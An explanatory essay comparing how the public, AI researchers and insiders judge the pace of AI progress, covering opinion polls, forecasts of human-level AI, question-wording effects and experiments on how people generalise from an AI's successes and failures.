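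Worry is also a poor measure of how capable people expect AI to become, because non-users seem to worry most about its effects while expecting it to be able to do the least. In the same survey, 70% of people who didn't use AI worried about job losses, compared with 54% of those who used it every day at work. In Anthropic's later expectations survey, people who had never tried AI expected it to be able to do the least by 2030.

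Pollsters can change the apparent balance of opinion by removing the middle answers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that in February 2026, 16% of US adults expected AI to affect society positively over 20 years and 40% negatively, while 31% chose an equal mix and 13% weren't sure. In October, an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll found that 42% called AI good for society and 57% called it bad, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The favourable share was more than twice as large in October, despite months of alarming news about AI.

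Opinion probably didn't improve that much. If the same people had answered both polls without changing their minds, about three in five of those in the middle or undecided in February would have given a favourable answer in the other poll. The questions also differed in time frame, with one about the next 20 years and the other about AI now. A pollster could separate these effects by giving each version to a random half of the same sample.

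### Opinion in other countries

The polling company Ipsos asks people in many countries whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. In its 2026 AI Monitor, 85% of respondents in China, 80% in India and 77% in Indonesia thought they did, compared with 38% in the United States, The Korea Times reports. The share was similarly low in Britain, France and the Netherlands, and about half in Japan.

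These differences are larger than the gap between American experts and the American public, but they don't show that people in China extrapolate from trends while people in France don't. The Korea Times article suggests that views depend partly on whether AI replaces expertise people already have or provides expertise they lack. It also notes that AI researchers educated in Asia see a higher risk of catastrophe than those educated in North America or Europe. People can evidently expect useful products without thinking that the technology is safe or that it will remain limited.

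British polls show a link between AI use and attitudes similar to the one in American polls. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59% of people in Britain have an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, rising to 76% among those who don't use AI. Daily users are the only group with more favourable than unfavourable opinions, at 41% to 34%. The Office for National Statistics found that 38% of British adults thought AI brought more risks than benefits, and 32% wouldn't trust it with any of the tasks listed. People can think AI is able to do a task without trusting it to, so the 32% don't necessarily have a low opinion of its abilities.

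### Is AI moving too fast?

Polls about the speed of AI development most directly challenge the idea that the public looks only at what AI can do now. YouGov (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI development was moving too fast was 71% in early May, 65% three weeks later and 63% in July. Other pollsters got similar results. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a Fox News figure of 59% from January. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports 64% from a late September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC.

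The three answers in the first YouGov poll add up to 100%, while those in the later polls leave 11% or 12% of people unaccounted for, presumably because they could say they weren't sure. This difference may explain some of the apparent eight-point fall in the YouGov figure between early May and July. The last column of the table leaves out the people unaccounted for.

| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among those who chose one of the three |
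|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January (RealClearPolling) | 59% | 33% | 6% | 60% |
| Pew, February (Gottfried and colleagues) | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
| YouGov, July | 63% | 24% | 2% | 71% |
| AP-NORC, September (Labow) | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

On this basis, the fall disappears, and there is no sign of a steady trend during the year. The choice of pollster seems to matter more than the month, because Pew and YouGov get 71% to 75% and the other two get 60% to 65%.

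Most Americans say AI is moving too fast, so they must have noticed that it is changing. But "too fast" means faster than they would like, or faster than they think governments and workers can handle, so the answer doesn't show how fast they think AI is changing. A person who expects slow progress may still find it too fast, and one who expects very rapid progress may welcome it. The answer also doesn't separate the public from insiders, since the Los Angeles Times reports that even leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown.

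Party differences suggest that the answers are partly political. In early May, YouGov found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. Labow reports that the figures were 76% and 54% in the September poll. Some of the change may be due to the polls coming from different pollsters, but Republicans are unlikely to have decided over the summer that AI was improving more slowly. President Trump had argued against a slowdown because of competition with China, which gave his supporters a reason to object less to the same rate of progress.

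Many people who think AI is moving too fast don't want to stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September poll in which very few Americans wanted to halt AI completely and most thought the country needed to develop it faster than China. In Anthropic's Public Record survey, only 27% put slowing development for safety among their top three ways to make AI benefit humanity. More people chose legal liability for AI companies (47%) or putting safety before growth (44%). Limiting people to three choices lowers the figure for each, but the results also show that people can say AI is moving "too fast" without objecting strongly.

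How fast AI is adopted is also a separate question from how fast it improves. The software company Pega asked over 2,000 adults in Britain about AI in public services, and only 10% wanted the government to introduce it as quickly as possible, according to TechRadar's *Citizens want the benefits of AI, but they also want to know*. Even among regular AI users, the figure was 18%. Pega sells software to governments, so it has an interest in the subject. The poll also doesn't show how fast respondents think AI is improving, since someone could want a slow introduction because they expect the technology to be much better in two years.

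Quinnipiac University (2026) came closer to measuring how people see the rate of progress. In a poll published in March, 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast and 8% said not as fast. People can give any of these answers whether they welcome AI or fear it. They are judging the rate of progress rather than its level, because they have to compare the progress they think they have seen with what they had expected.

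Half of the public therefore says that its earlier expectations were too low. Some people may have misremembered what they expected, particularly after hearing so often that AI's progress is astonishing. The 38% are hard to interpret, because they could include both people who expected a revolution and people who expected little and have noticed little. But if most Americans thought that AI had failed to live up to its promises, far more than 8% should have said it was developing more slowly than they expected.

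## When does each group expect human-level AI?

Surveys define human-level AI differently, but it broadly means AI that does most or all tasks as well as people. The public has sometimes expected it decades earlier than researchers have, even though the public should always give the later date if it looked only at today's systems and insiders looked only at trends.

### When non-experts gave the earlier date

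*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) asked three groups when there would be a 50% chance that AI could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answer was 2061 among 200 authors from AI conferences, 2065 among 101 robotics experts, and 2039 among 548 readers of The Conversation, a news site written largely by academics. The readers also gave earlier dates for a 10% and a 90% chance.

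These readers don't represent the public, since 85% had a degree. They had also come to the survey from an article about Libratus, a program that had just beaten some of the world's best poker players, which may help explain their answers. Someone who judges AI by comparing it with people would have good reason, after reading about that win, to expect human-level AI soon. A researcher was more likely to know how little else such a program could do. Comparing AI with people can therefore lead someone to predict an early date or a late one, depending on which task they have in mind.

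Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) reports an even earlier date from a representative sample of 2,000 US adults. In 2018, the median respondent gave a 54% chance that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human by 2028. Machine-learning researchers surveyed a year later for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060.

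The 54% figure may not mean much, because people often answer "about 50%" when they have no idea. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public assumes AI will stay as it is. In 2018, the AI most people knew was probably an error-prone voice assistant.

More recently, the public has given later dates than experts on some questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the public's median date for AI that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts. In Anthropic's survey, the public also expected less of AI by 2030 than staff did. But both surveys asked about particular abilities, so they don't show that the public now expects human-level AI later than experts do.

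Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a third recent study, in which economists, AI experts, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) and members of the public judged the likelihood of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The four groups gave fairly similar answers, though the public and the AI experts were both somewhat more inclined than the superforecasters to expect rapid progress towards something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for human-level AI.

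### How researchers' dates have moved

Researchers disagree, so the date for "experts" depends on who answers. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used the same definition as Walsh and got a median of 2040 from 170 respondents. Of these, 72 had attended conferences on AGI, then a small specialism whose members wanted to build human-level AI directly. Their median was also 2040, while the medians of the other three groups were between 2048 and 2050. The AGI specialists, perhaps the closest group at the time to today's insiders, thus gave almost the same date as Walsh's newspaper-style readership did four years later, while mainstream researchers expected a longer wait.

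The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has questioned authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. It asks some respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about what will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

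In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance in five years. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, average the curves and take the year in which the average reaches 50% as the forecast date. This isn't the date chosen by the median researcher, although people often describe it that way. If half the respondents were certain of 2030 and the other half of 2100, the average would be 50% throughout the years between, none of which any respondent had predicted.

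| Survey year | 50% chance that AI can do every task | 50% chance that AI can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest survey. AI Impacts ran the survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. About 10% of the invited researchers replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

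Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. Over the next year, after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it moved 13 years earlier. Someone who extrapolates a steady trend has no reason to change the date while the trend continues, so the jump suggests that progress had surprised many researchers. Researchers had not always responded to progress by expecting AI sooner. When *Forecasting AI Progress* resurveyed people in 2019 who had answered the 2016 survey, their combined date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076.

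The 2023 survey gives another reason to doubt that researchers get their dates from trend lines. Grace and colleagues also asked about the same 32 specific tasks as the year before, and the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average. For 11 of the tasks, the date moved later. If researchers had built their forecast for "every task" from their forecasts for particular tasks, they would hardly have moved it 13 years earlier. The overall date may instead reflect a general impression of how well AI is doing, which is roughly how people commonly claim the public judges AI progress.

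### Every task or every occupation

The gap between the two columns of the table is even harder to explain. An occupation is made up of tasks, so AI that beats people at every task should be able to do every job, or very nearly. Yet in 2023 the researchers' date for occupations was 2116, which is 69 years later than their date for tasks. They also expected each of the 39 specific tasks in that survey, including wiring a new house and proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, to be feasible within 27 years, so it isn't obvious what they thought would take so much longer.

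Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possible explanations. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. They most often named computing and mathematical jobs, the category that includes their own. Thinking about particular jobs may have made respondents more cautious. If so, AI researchers also give later dates when a question makes them picture AI doing a real person's work.

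Some respondents may have taken the question to be about when employers will replace people, even though they were explicitly told to ignore adoption. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* when they write that the later date requires economic deployment.

### Naming the year or naming the chance

AI Impacts also varies the form of its questions. Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the chance of the milestone within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The two forms should lead to the same forecast, but in 2023 respondents who estimated years put a 50% chance of AI doing every task 17 years away, while those who estimated chances put it 34 years away.

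Because AI Impacts assigned the forms at random, the wording very probably caused the 17-year difference, which is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That shift is still real, since both surveys combined the two forms with equal weight, and even the later of the two 2023 dates was earlier than the combined 2022 date. But comparing a survey of the public with a survey of experts can easily be misleading if they used different forms. Zhang and Dafoe supplied the year and asked for the chance, the form that tends to produce later dates, so the wording probably doesn't explain why the public's date was so early.

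In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving both forms to both groups. In May 2024, they asked 582 AI researchers and a representative sample of 825 US adults when AI would have subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel things from its own point of view. The table gives the median answers.

| Question | AI researchers | US adults |
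|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI has subjective experience now (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year when the chance reaches 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year when the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year when the chance reaches 90% | 2100 | 2075 |

Whether the public or researchers seem more doubtful that AI will have subjective experience depends on the form of the question. The public gives a lower chance of it happening by 2100, but an earlier year for a 90% chance. This is probably because the question asking for a year didn't allow "never" as an answer, so people who thought AI would never have subjective experience still had to name a year. When asked about 2100, they could answer 0%. This affects the public more, because its median estimate of the chance that AI will never have subjective experience was 25%, compared with 10% among researchers.

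Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the two forms of the question in the date at which the chance reached 50%. They therefore didn't reproduce the large effect that AI Impacts found, perhaps because they asked about feeling rather than ability. The 50% dates of the researchers and the public didn't differ significantly either.

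The two groups' agreement about subjective experience is poor evidence of how either judges AI's abilities. There is no benchmark for subjective experience, so the researchers had no trend to extrapolate. The public seems to connect subjective experience with ability more closely than researchers do, since most US adults thought AI would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, and most researchers disagreed.

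Forecast dates can differ widely between surveys. The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, asked US adults in its 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey when sentient AI would arrive. The median forecast was five years, or about 2028. A year later, Dreksler and colleagues got 2050 from a similar population. Americans are unlikely to have added more than two decades to their forecast in a year, so the difference probably has more to do with how the questions were asked.

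### Doubts about current methods

Many researchers doubt that the methods behind recent progress can lead to human-level AI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its 2025 panel report on the future of AI research. Of the respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

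A smaller poll suggests that this doubt persisted after another year and a half of progress. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about AI that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 52% said building it would take a fundamental breakthrough, 19% said current methods were enough, and 26% said they might be.

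Yet in the Cybernews poll, 22% of the same researchers said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Together they make up about two thirds of the sample, so at least 18% of respondents must have both given an early date and believed that AGI needs a breakthrough.

A person can doubt that current methods are enough and still expect AI to keep improving at its past rate, if they think researchers will keep finding new methods. Moore's law held for decades because engineers kept inventing new ways to make chips, and anyone who had extrapolated only from the methods of 1975 would have expected it to end much sooner. The AAAI result shows that many experts don't believe in extending current methods, but it doesn't show that they reject trend extrapolation.

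### Dates from insiders and people close to them

Surveys of academic authors probably include too few insiders. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its sample underrepresents researchers at leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences used for the survey. Insiders' forecasts therefore come mostly from people who choose to share them publicly, and those with striking forecasts may be more inclined to do so.

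Sarma and colleagues write that some leaders of the top laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a much later date, 2050, for AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, assuming that such AI arrives this century.

In November 2026, several well-known commentators moved up their predicted dates for human-level AI after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a report on Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that AI development there, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outsiders can't judge how convincing the data are, because Anthropic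 redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, responded that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, "will be happening in 2027 after all". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, put the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he also warned that some people were overreacting and complained that others should have changed their minds months earlier.

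These forecasts depend on both the past rate of progress and any change in that rate. Suppose AI would need another eight years to match people at its old pace. If progress is now twice as fast and stays that way, AI will need four years, and if each improvement speeds up the next, it will need fewer than four. The people who give the earliest dates therefore expect AI to improve faster than it has in the past.

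The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast in large part because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His argument combines comparison with people and extrapolation, since he watched AI approach the best mathematicians and inferred how fast it could approach the best people in other fields. That inference depends on how similar those fields are to mathematics, which is unusual in that a computer can check a proof.

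Later that month, Patel published a debate in which the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Part of the ten-year gap between Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 comes from their definitions, since AI could match the best experts in every field well before it had automated everything people do.

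### Expecting AI soon but little change in daily life

The Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* gives separate forecasts for what AI will be able to do and what it will actually be doing. It defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and puts the chance of it at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The forecast is based partly on METR's measurements, which show exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can complete.

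The post then estimates the "diffusion gap" between the arrival of such AI and AI doing even half of all knowledge work. It gives a 50% chance that the gap will be less than ten years. Adding ten years to 2034 gives 2044, which is only a rough date because medians don't strictly add up. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after becoming useful for them, but AI has so far spread faster.

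Economists make a similar distinction when they forecast growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the three-scenario study that Klement describes, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Even if AI came close to AGI by 2030, the median forecast for economic growth was 4% a year or less in every group except the AI experts.

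That is far below the 17.1% implied by the answers of Anthropic's staff, but 4% would still be nearly twice last year's growth. Writing about the same study, Klement calls the expected effect "moderate at best", while Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, stresses that the fastest scenarios could bring growth not seen since the Second World War, along with a fall in the share of people in the workforce.

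Astral Codex Ten's definition of human-level AI covers only knowledge work, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered only non-physical tasks. AI could meet either definition without being able to repair a boiler or lift a patient out of bed, so a nurse could expect AGI by 2034 and still expect most of the work on her ward to change little by then.

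## Why do people judge AI by comparing it with humans?

Human abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, and someone who has mastered a hard skill has normally learned the easier ones too. A nurse who watches a new colleague work out a tricky drug dose will therefore assume that he can also read a label and tell two patients apart, and she is almost certainly right. Everyone makes inferences like this because nobody has time to test each new acquaintance on everything.

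People also infer a machine's broader abilities from how well it does one task, as they do with other people, but this works much less well for machines. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) distinguishes performance, how well a system does a particular task, from competence, the broader ability we would expect of a person who could do that task. Someone who says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park can surely also say what shape a Frisbee is and whether a three-month-old could play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could write the caption but could not answer those questions. Chatbots now answer them easily, but people still have to guess what a system can do from the few things they have seen it do.

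### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured these guesses. Their term "human generalization function" describes how a person's belief that an AI will answer one question correctly depends on its answer to another. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to get a question right, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 tasks, from law and economics to logic puzzles.

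For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's beliefs about the other. People don't think that a correct answer about a sitcom reveals anything about arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's beliefs, and asked about those more often. Given one pair that had changed beliefs and one that hadn't, the model picked the one that had 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right, so people's inferences follow a shared pattern. Wrong answers also change beliefs more often than right ones. The model predicted that people would revise their belief 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

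The researchers then checked whether eight AI models lived up to these expectations. For each question, they calculated

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *b* is the person's belief that the AI will be right, *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *α* is the extra weight on wrong answers. When both kinds of answer counted equally (*α* = 1), GPT-4 matched people's expectations best. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, which suits a user who relies on AI only when at least 99% sure, GPT-4 came last. Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can give people false confidence.

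That conclusion rests on small differences. In the 99% case, the eight models' scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. The beliefs were also the small model's predictions of what people would think, and the survey participants judged unnamed, hypothetical AI systems. The study supports the claim that people generalise in predictable ways more strongly than the claim that more capable models mislead them more.

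Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, looked at one pattern in particular. They suggest that people project human difficulty onto AI, assuming that whatever is hard for a person is hard for a machine. They write this as

perceived difficulty for AI = *λ* × difficulty for humans + (1 − *λ*) × actual difficulty for AI

where *λ* runs from 0, for someone who doesn't project at all, to 1, for someone who judges the task entirely by how hard people find it.

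To test this, the researchers took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, and it was about as likely to fail an easy problem as a hard one. The researchers then asked 911 people to predict how ChatGPT had done and paid them for accuracy. The participants expected it to get about 90% of the easiest problems right but only 65% of the hardest.

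On average, participants expected ChatGPT to get 80% right, which is very close to its actual score, though they overrated it on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones. Comparing AI with people therefore doesn't have to make anyone think less of it. This fits Anthropic's survey, which found that the public and staff can agree about AI's current level, at least on some tasks.

A second part of the experiment showed how a single result changed people's expectations of ChatGPT. Their expectations rose more when they saw it solve a hard problem than an easy one, and fell more when they saw it fail an easy problem than a hard one. Both reactions would be sensible if they were judging a student.

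Dreyfuss and Raux found something similar outside the laboratory, with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents real examples of the chatbot misunderstanding a question. Some parents saw mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. Others saw answers that were equally useless but stranger, such as recommending baby food. Afterwards, 49% of the first group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to some articles, compared with 39% of the second group. The first group was also more likely to use the chatbot (3.3% compared with 1.3%), but those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people.

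### How the same rule misleads in both directions

Suppose Ann and Ben each meet a new problem-solver and think it equally likely to be strong or weak. They expect the success rates in the first two rows of the table, based on their experience of people. The problem-solver is actually an AI with the rates in the last row.

| | Solves a hard proof | Solves a child's puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong person | 50% | 99% |
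| Weak person | 1% | 70% |
| The AI | 50% | 70% |

Ann sees the AI solve a hard proof. A strong person is 50 times as likely as a weak one to do that, so she becomes 98% sure that the AI is strong and expects it to solve a child's puzzle 98% of the time, when it actually does so 70% of the time. Ben sees the same AI fail a child's puzzle. A weak person is 30 times as likely as a strong one to fail it, so he becomes 97% sure that the AI is weak and gives it about a 3% chance of solving a hard proof, when the true chance is 50%.

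Ann credits the AI with common sense it doesn't have, and Ben dismisses the AI. Both have reasoned correctly from what they know about people. Each has evidence that would be nearly decisive about a human, so neither will be persuaded by the other's story. But they mistakenly assume that the AI must resemble one of the first two rows.

People have seen AI systems succeed at tasks that are hard for humans and fail at easy ones. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. She also describes how researchers at Apple made several models do much worse on simple arithmetic problems by adding an irrelevant detail, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Current models may well solve such problems, but many people formed their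 opinion of AI from a failure like this one.

### Do the findings hold for newer AI?

The AI models in these experiments are now several generations old. That matters less than it would for a study of AI's abilities, because the researchers were studying people. But people have since had more practice with AI and may have learned that its strengths and weaknesses differ from their own.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found less projection than they had expected. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents whenever it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents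 after five. Bids differed by only about a cent between people who saw errors on easy diagrams and people who saw them on hard ones, and that difference could easily have been chance.

This is weak evidence against projection. The researchers designed the study to detect a difference of about five cents, so they could have missed a smaller one. The diagrams had only three to seven boxes, so they probably varied much less in difficulty than problems ranging from primary-school sums to high-school mathematics. Participants also saw ten results and a summary, so they had a better chance of spotting the tool's real pattern than someone who sees a screenshot of one embarrassing mistake. An exploratory analysis suggested that errors on easy tasks might still put off people who rarely read or watch anything about AI.

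In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI that was good at one task to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against this. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy carry over unevenly from one kind of task to another. Those beliefs were also the strongest predictor of whether people handed a decision to the AI, so someone put off by an early failure may never discover what the AI does well.

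None of these researchers told participants how an earlier version of the AI had done, so the experiments show how people reason from one task to another, but not whether they ignore improvement over time. The researchers also tested ordinary people rather than AI company staff, who may be just as likely to judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for humans.

### Losing trust after a mistake

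*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing each make mistakes. In the first of its five studies, 361 participants used information from business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. Some participants first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model along with the true results. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus.

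The model was the better choice in all five studies. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when they forecast student success, and 90–97% larger when they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, and in most of the studies this was true even of those who had seen it beat the human forecaster.

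Participants who had seen no forecasts trusted the model more than themselves, rating their confidence at 3.04 out of 5 for the model and 2.70 for themselves. Among those who had seen only the model's forecasts, confidence in the model was 2.49. This initial trust helps to reconcile the study with *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), which found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. Both findings can be true if people trust algorithms until they see one fail.

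Research on algorithm aversion, often cited to explain why people underrate AI, fits poorly with the idea that people judge AI by comparing it with humans. The model in these studies was more accurate than the participants, so a careful comparison would have led them to choose it. They seem to have held the model to a stricter standard than themselves, perhaps because they expect a machine to be right every time.

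### Moravec's paradox and the AI effect

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving, a mismatch now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception and movement feel effortless because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to perfect them, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. We judge a task's difficulty by how hard it is for our own brains, which is a poor guide to how hard it is to build a machine that does it.

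Researchers now use "jagged" to describe AI that does very well on some tasks and badly on others that seem similar or easier, so people can use the same product and disagree about how good it is. For example, an AI might handle 99% of letters correctly but only 60% of invoices. It would score about 80% on a test with equal numbers of each. It would be right 95% of the time in an office where nine tasks in ten are letters, but only 64% of the time in one where nine in ten are invoices. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* makes the general point that an AI does worse in an organisation than on a benchmark exactly when the organisation mostly uses it for the tasks it handles worst.

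Once a machine can do something, people often stop counting it as a sign of intelligence. This is called the "AI effect", and chess is the classic example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry instead. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov 18 years later, could only play chess.

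People used to treat chess as a sign of general intelligence because the humans who excel at it tend to be clever in other ways too. Deep Blue's victory showed that a machine could win without being clever in any other way, so sceptics were right to stop using chess as a test, even though AI researchers sometimes complain that they keep moving the goalposts.

The AI effect can still hide progress. If people cross each task off the list of things that need "real" intelligence as soon as a machine can do it, the list will only contain things that machines can't do, and AI will score zero on it every year, however quickly it improves. This is probably the most direct way that comparing AI with humans could make someone miss how fast AI is improving.

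Most of the evidence for the AI effect is anecdotal. One exception is a 2023 experiment by the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, who found that people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. But people can change their view of what makes humans special without lowering their opinion of AI.

### What encourages the comparison?

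Chatbots are designed to seem like people, writing in fluent sentences and calling themselves "I". Narayanan and Mitchell, in *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, note that people felt understood even by ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s. Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether seeming human affects how people judge an AI by presenting the same AI in two ways. One version had a name and typed out its answers, while the other was described as a "black box" and had no humanlike features. After 60 rounds of assigning mathematics problems to either the AI or a person, participants had to choose which to rely on. The best choice was the AI for hard problems and people for easy ones. Of those who saw the black box, 73% chose this, compared with 55% of those who saw the humanlike version. Each group had fewer than 60 people, but the researchers assigned them at random, so the result is better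 evidence of a cause than a survey could give.

Companies also invite the comparison in their marketing. Mitchell notes in The Yale Review that people now routinely describe AI as having "PhD-level intelligence", and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called ChatGPT a better diagnostician than most doctors. "PhD-level" is particularly misleading because it implies that AI can also do everything else a person with a PhD can be relied on to do. Even insiders often use a human comparison in their trend lines, measuring tasks by how long a person would need to do them.

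The same problem affects exams. A bar exam can test only a small sample of what a lawyer must know, and it works because few people could answer its questions without knowing much of the rest. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a test designed for humans is valid for an AI only if the AI misunderstands things in the same ways as humans do. Otherwise, the AI can give all the right answers without the understanding that those answers would indicate in a person.

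Journalists then pass these claims on to the public. Brooks complains that headlines use words such as "play" and "learn" for machines that do only a small part of what the words mean for people. AlphaGo, for instance, couldn't cope with a small change in the rules of Go, as a good human player can. People plausibly learn from such stories to see AI as a competitor, as the readers in Walsh's survey may have done from the poker article, but this is hard to prove.

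Many people misunderstand how chatbots work. In *How do people think AI works?*, the education researcher Punya Mishra (2026) analysed an August 2025 poll of 2,301 US adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. Asked what a chatbot does when it answers a question, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said a person writes the answer. Only 28% chose the correct answer, that it guesses which words should come next based on patterns it has learned.

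These mistakes don't explain very well why people compare AI with humans. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up answers like a search engine should expect it to find a fact that people find hard as easily as a simple one, rather than assume that what is hard for people is hard for AI. Many people may hold both ideas without noticing the conflict. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) found that people see AI as driven by reason and humans as driven by emotion, so even those who think AI has a mind don't imagine it as quite like their own.

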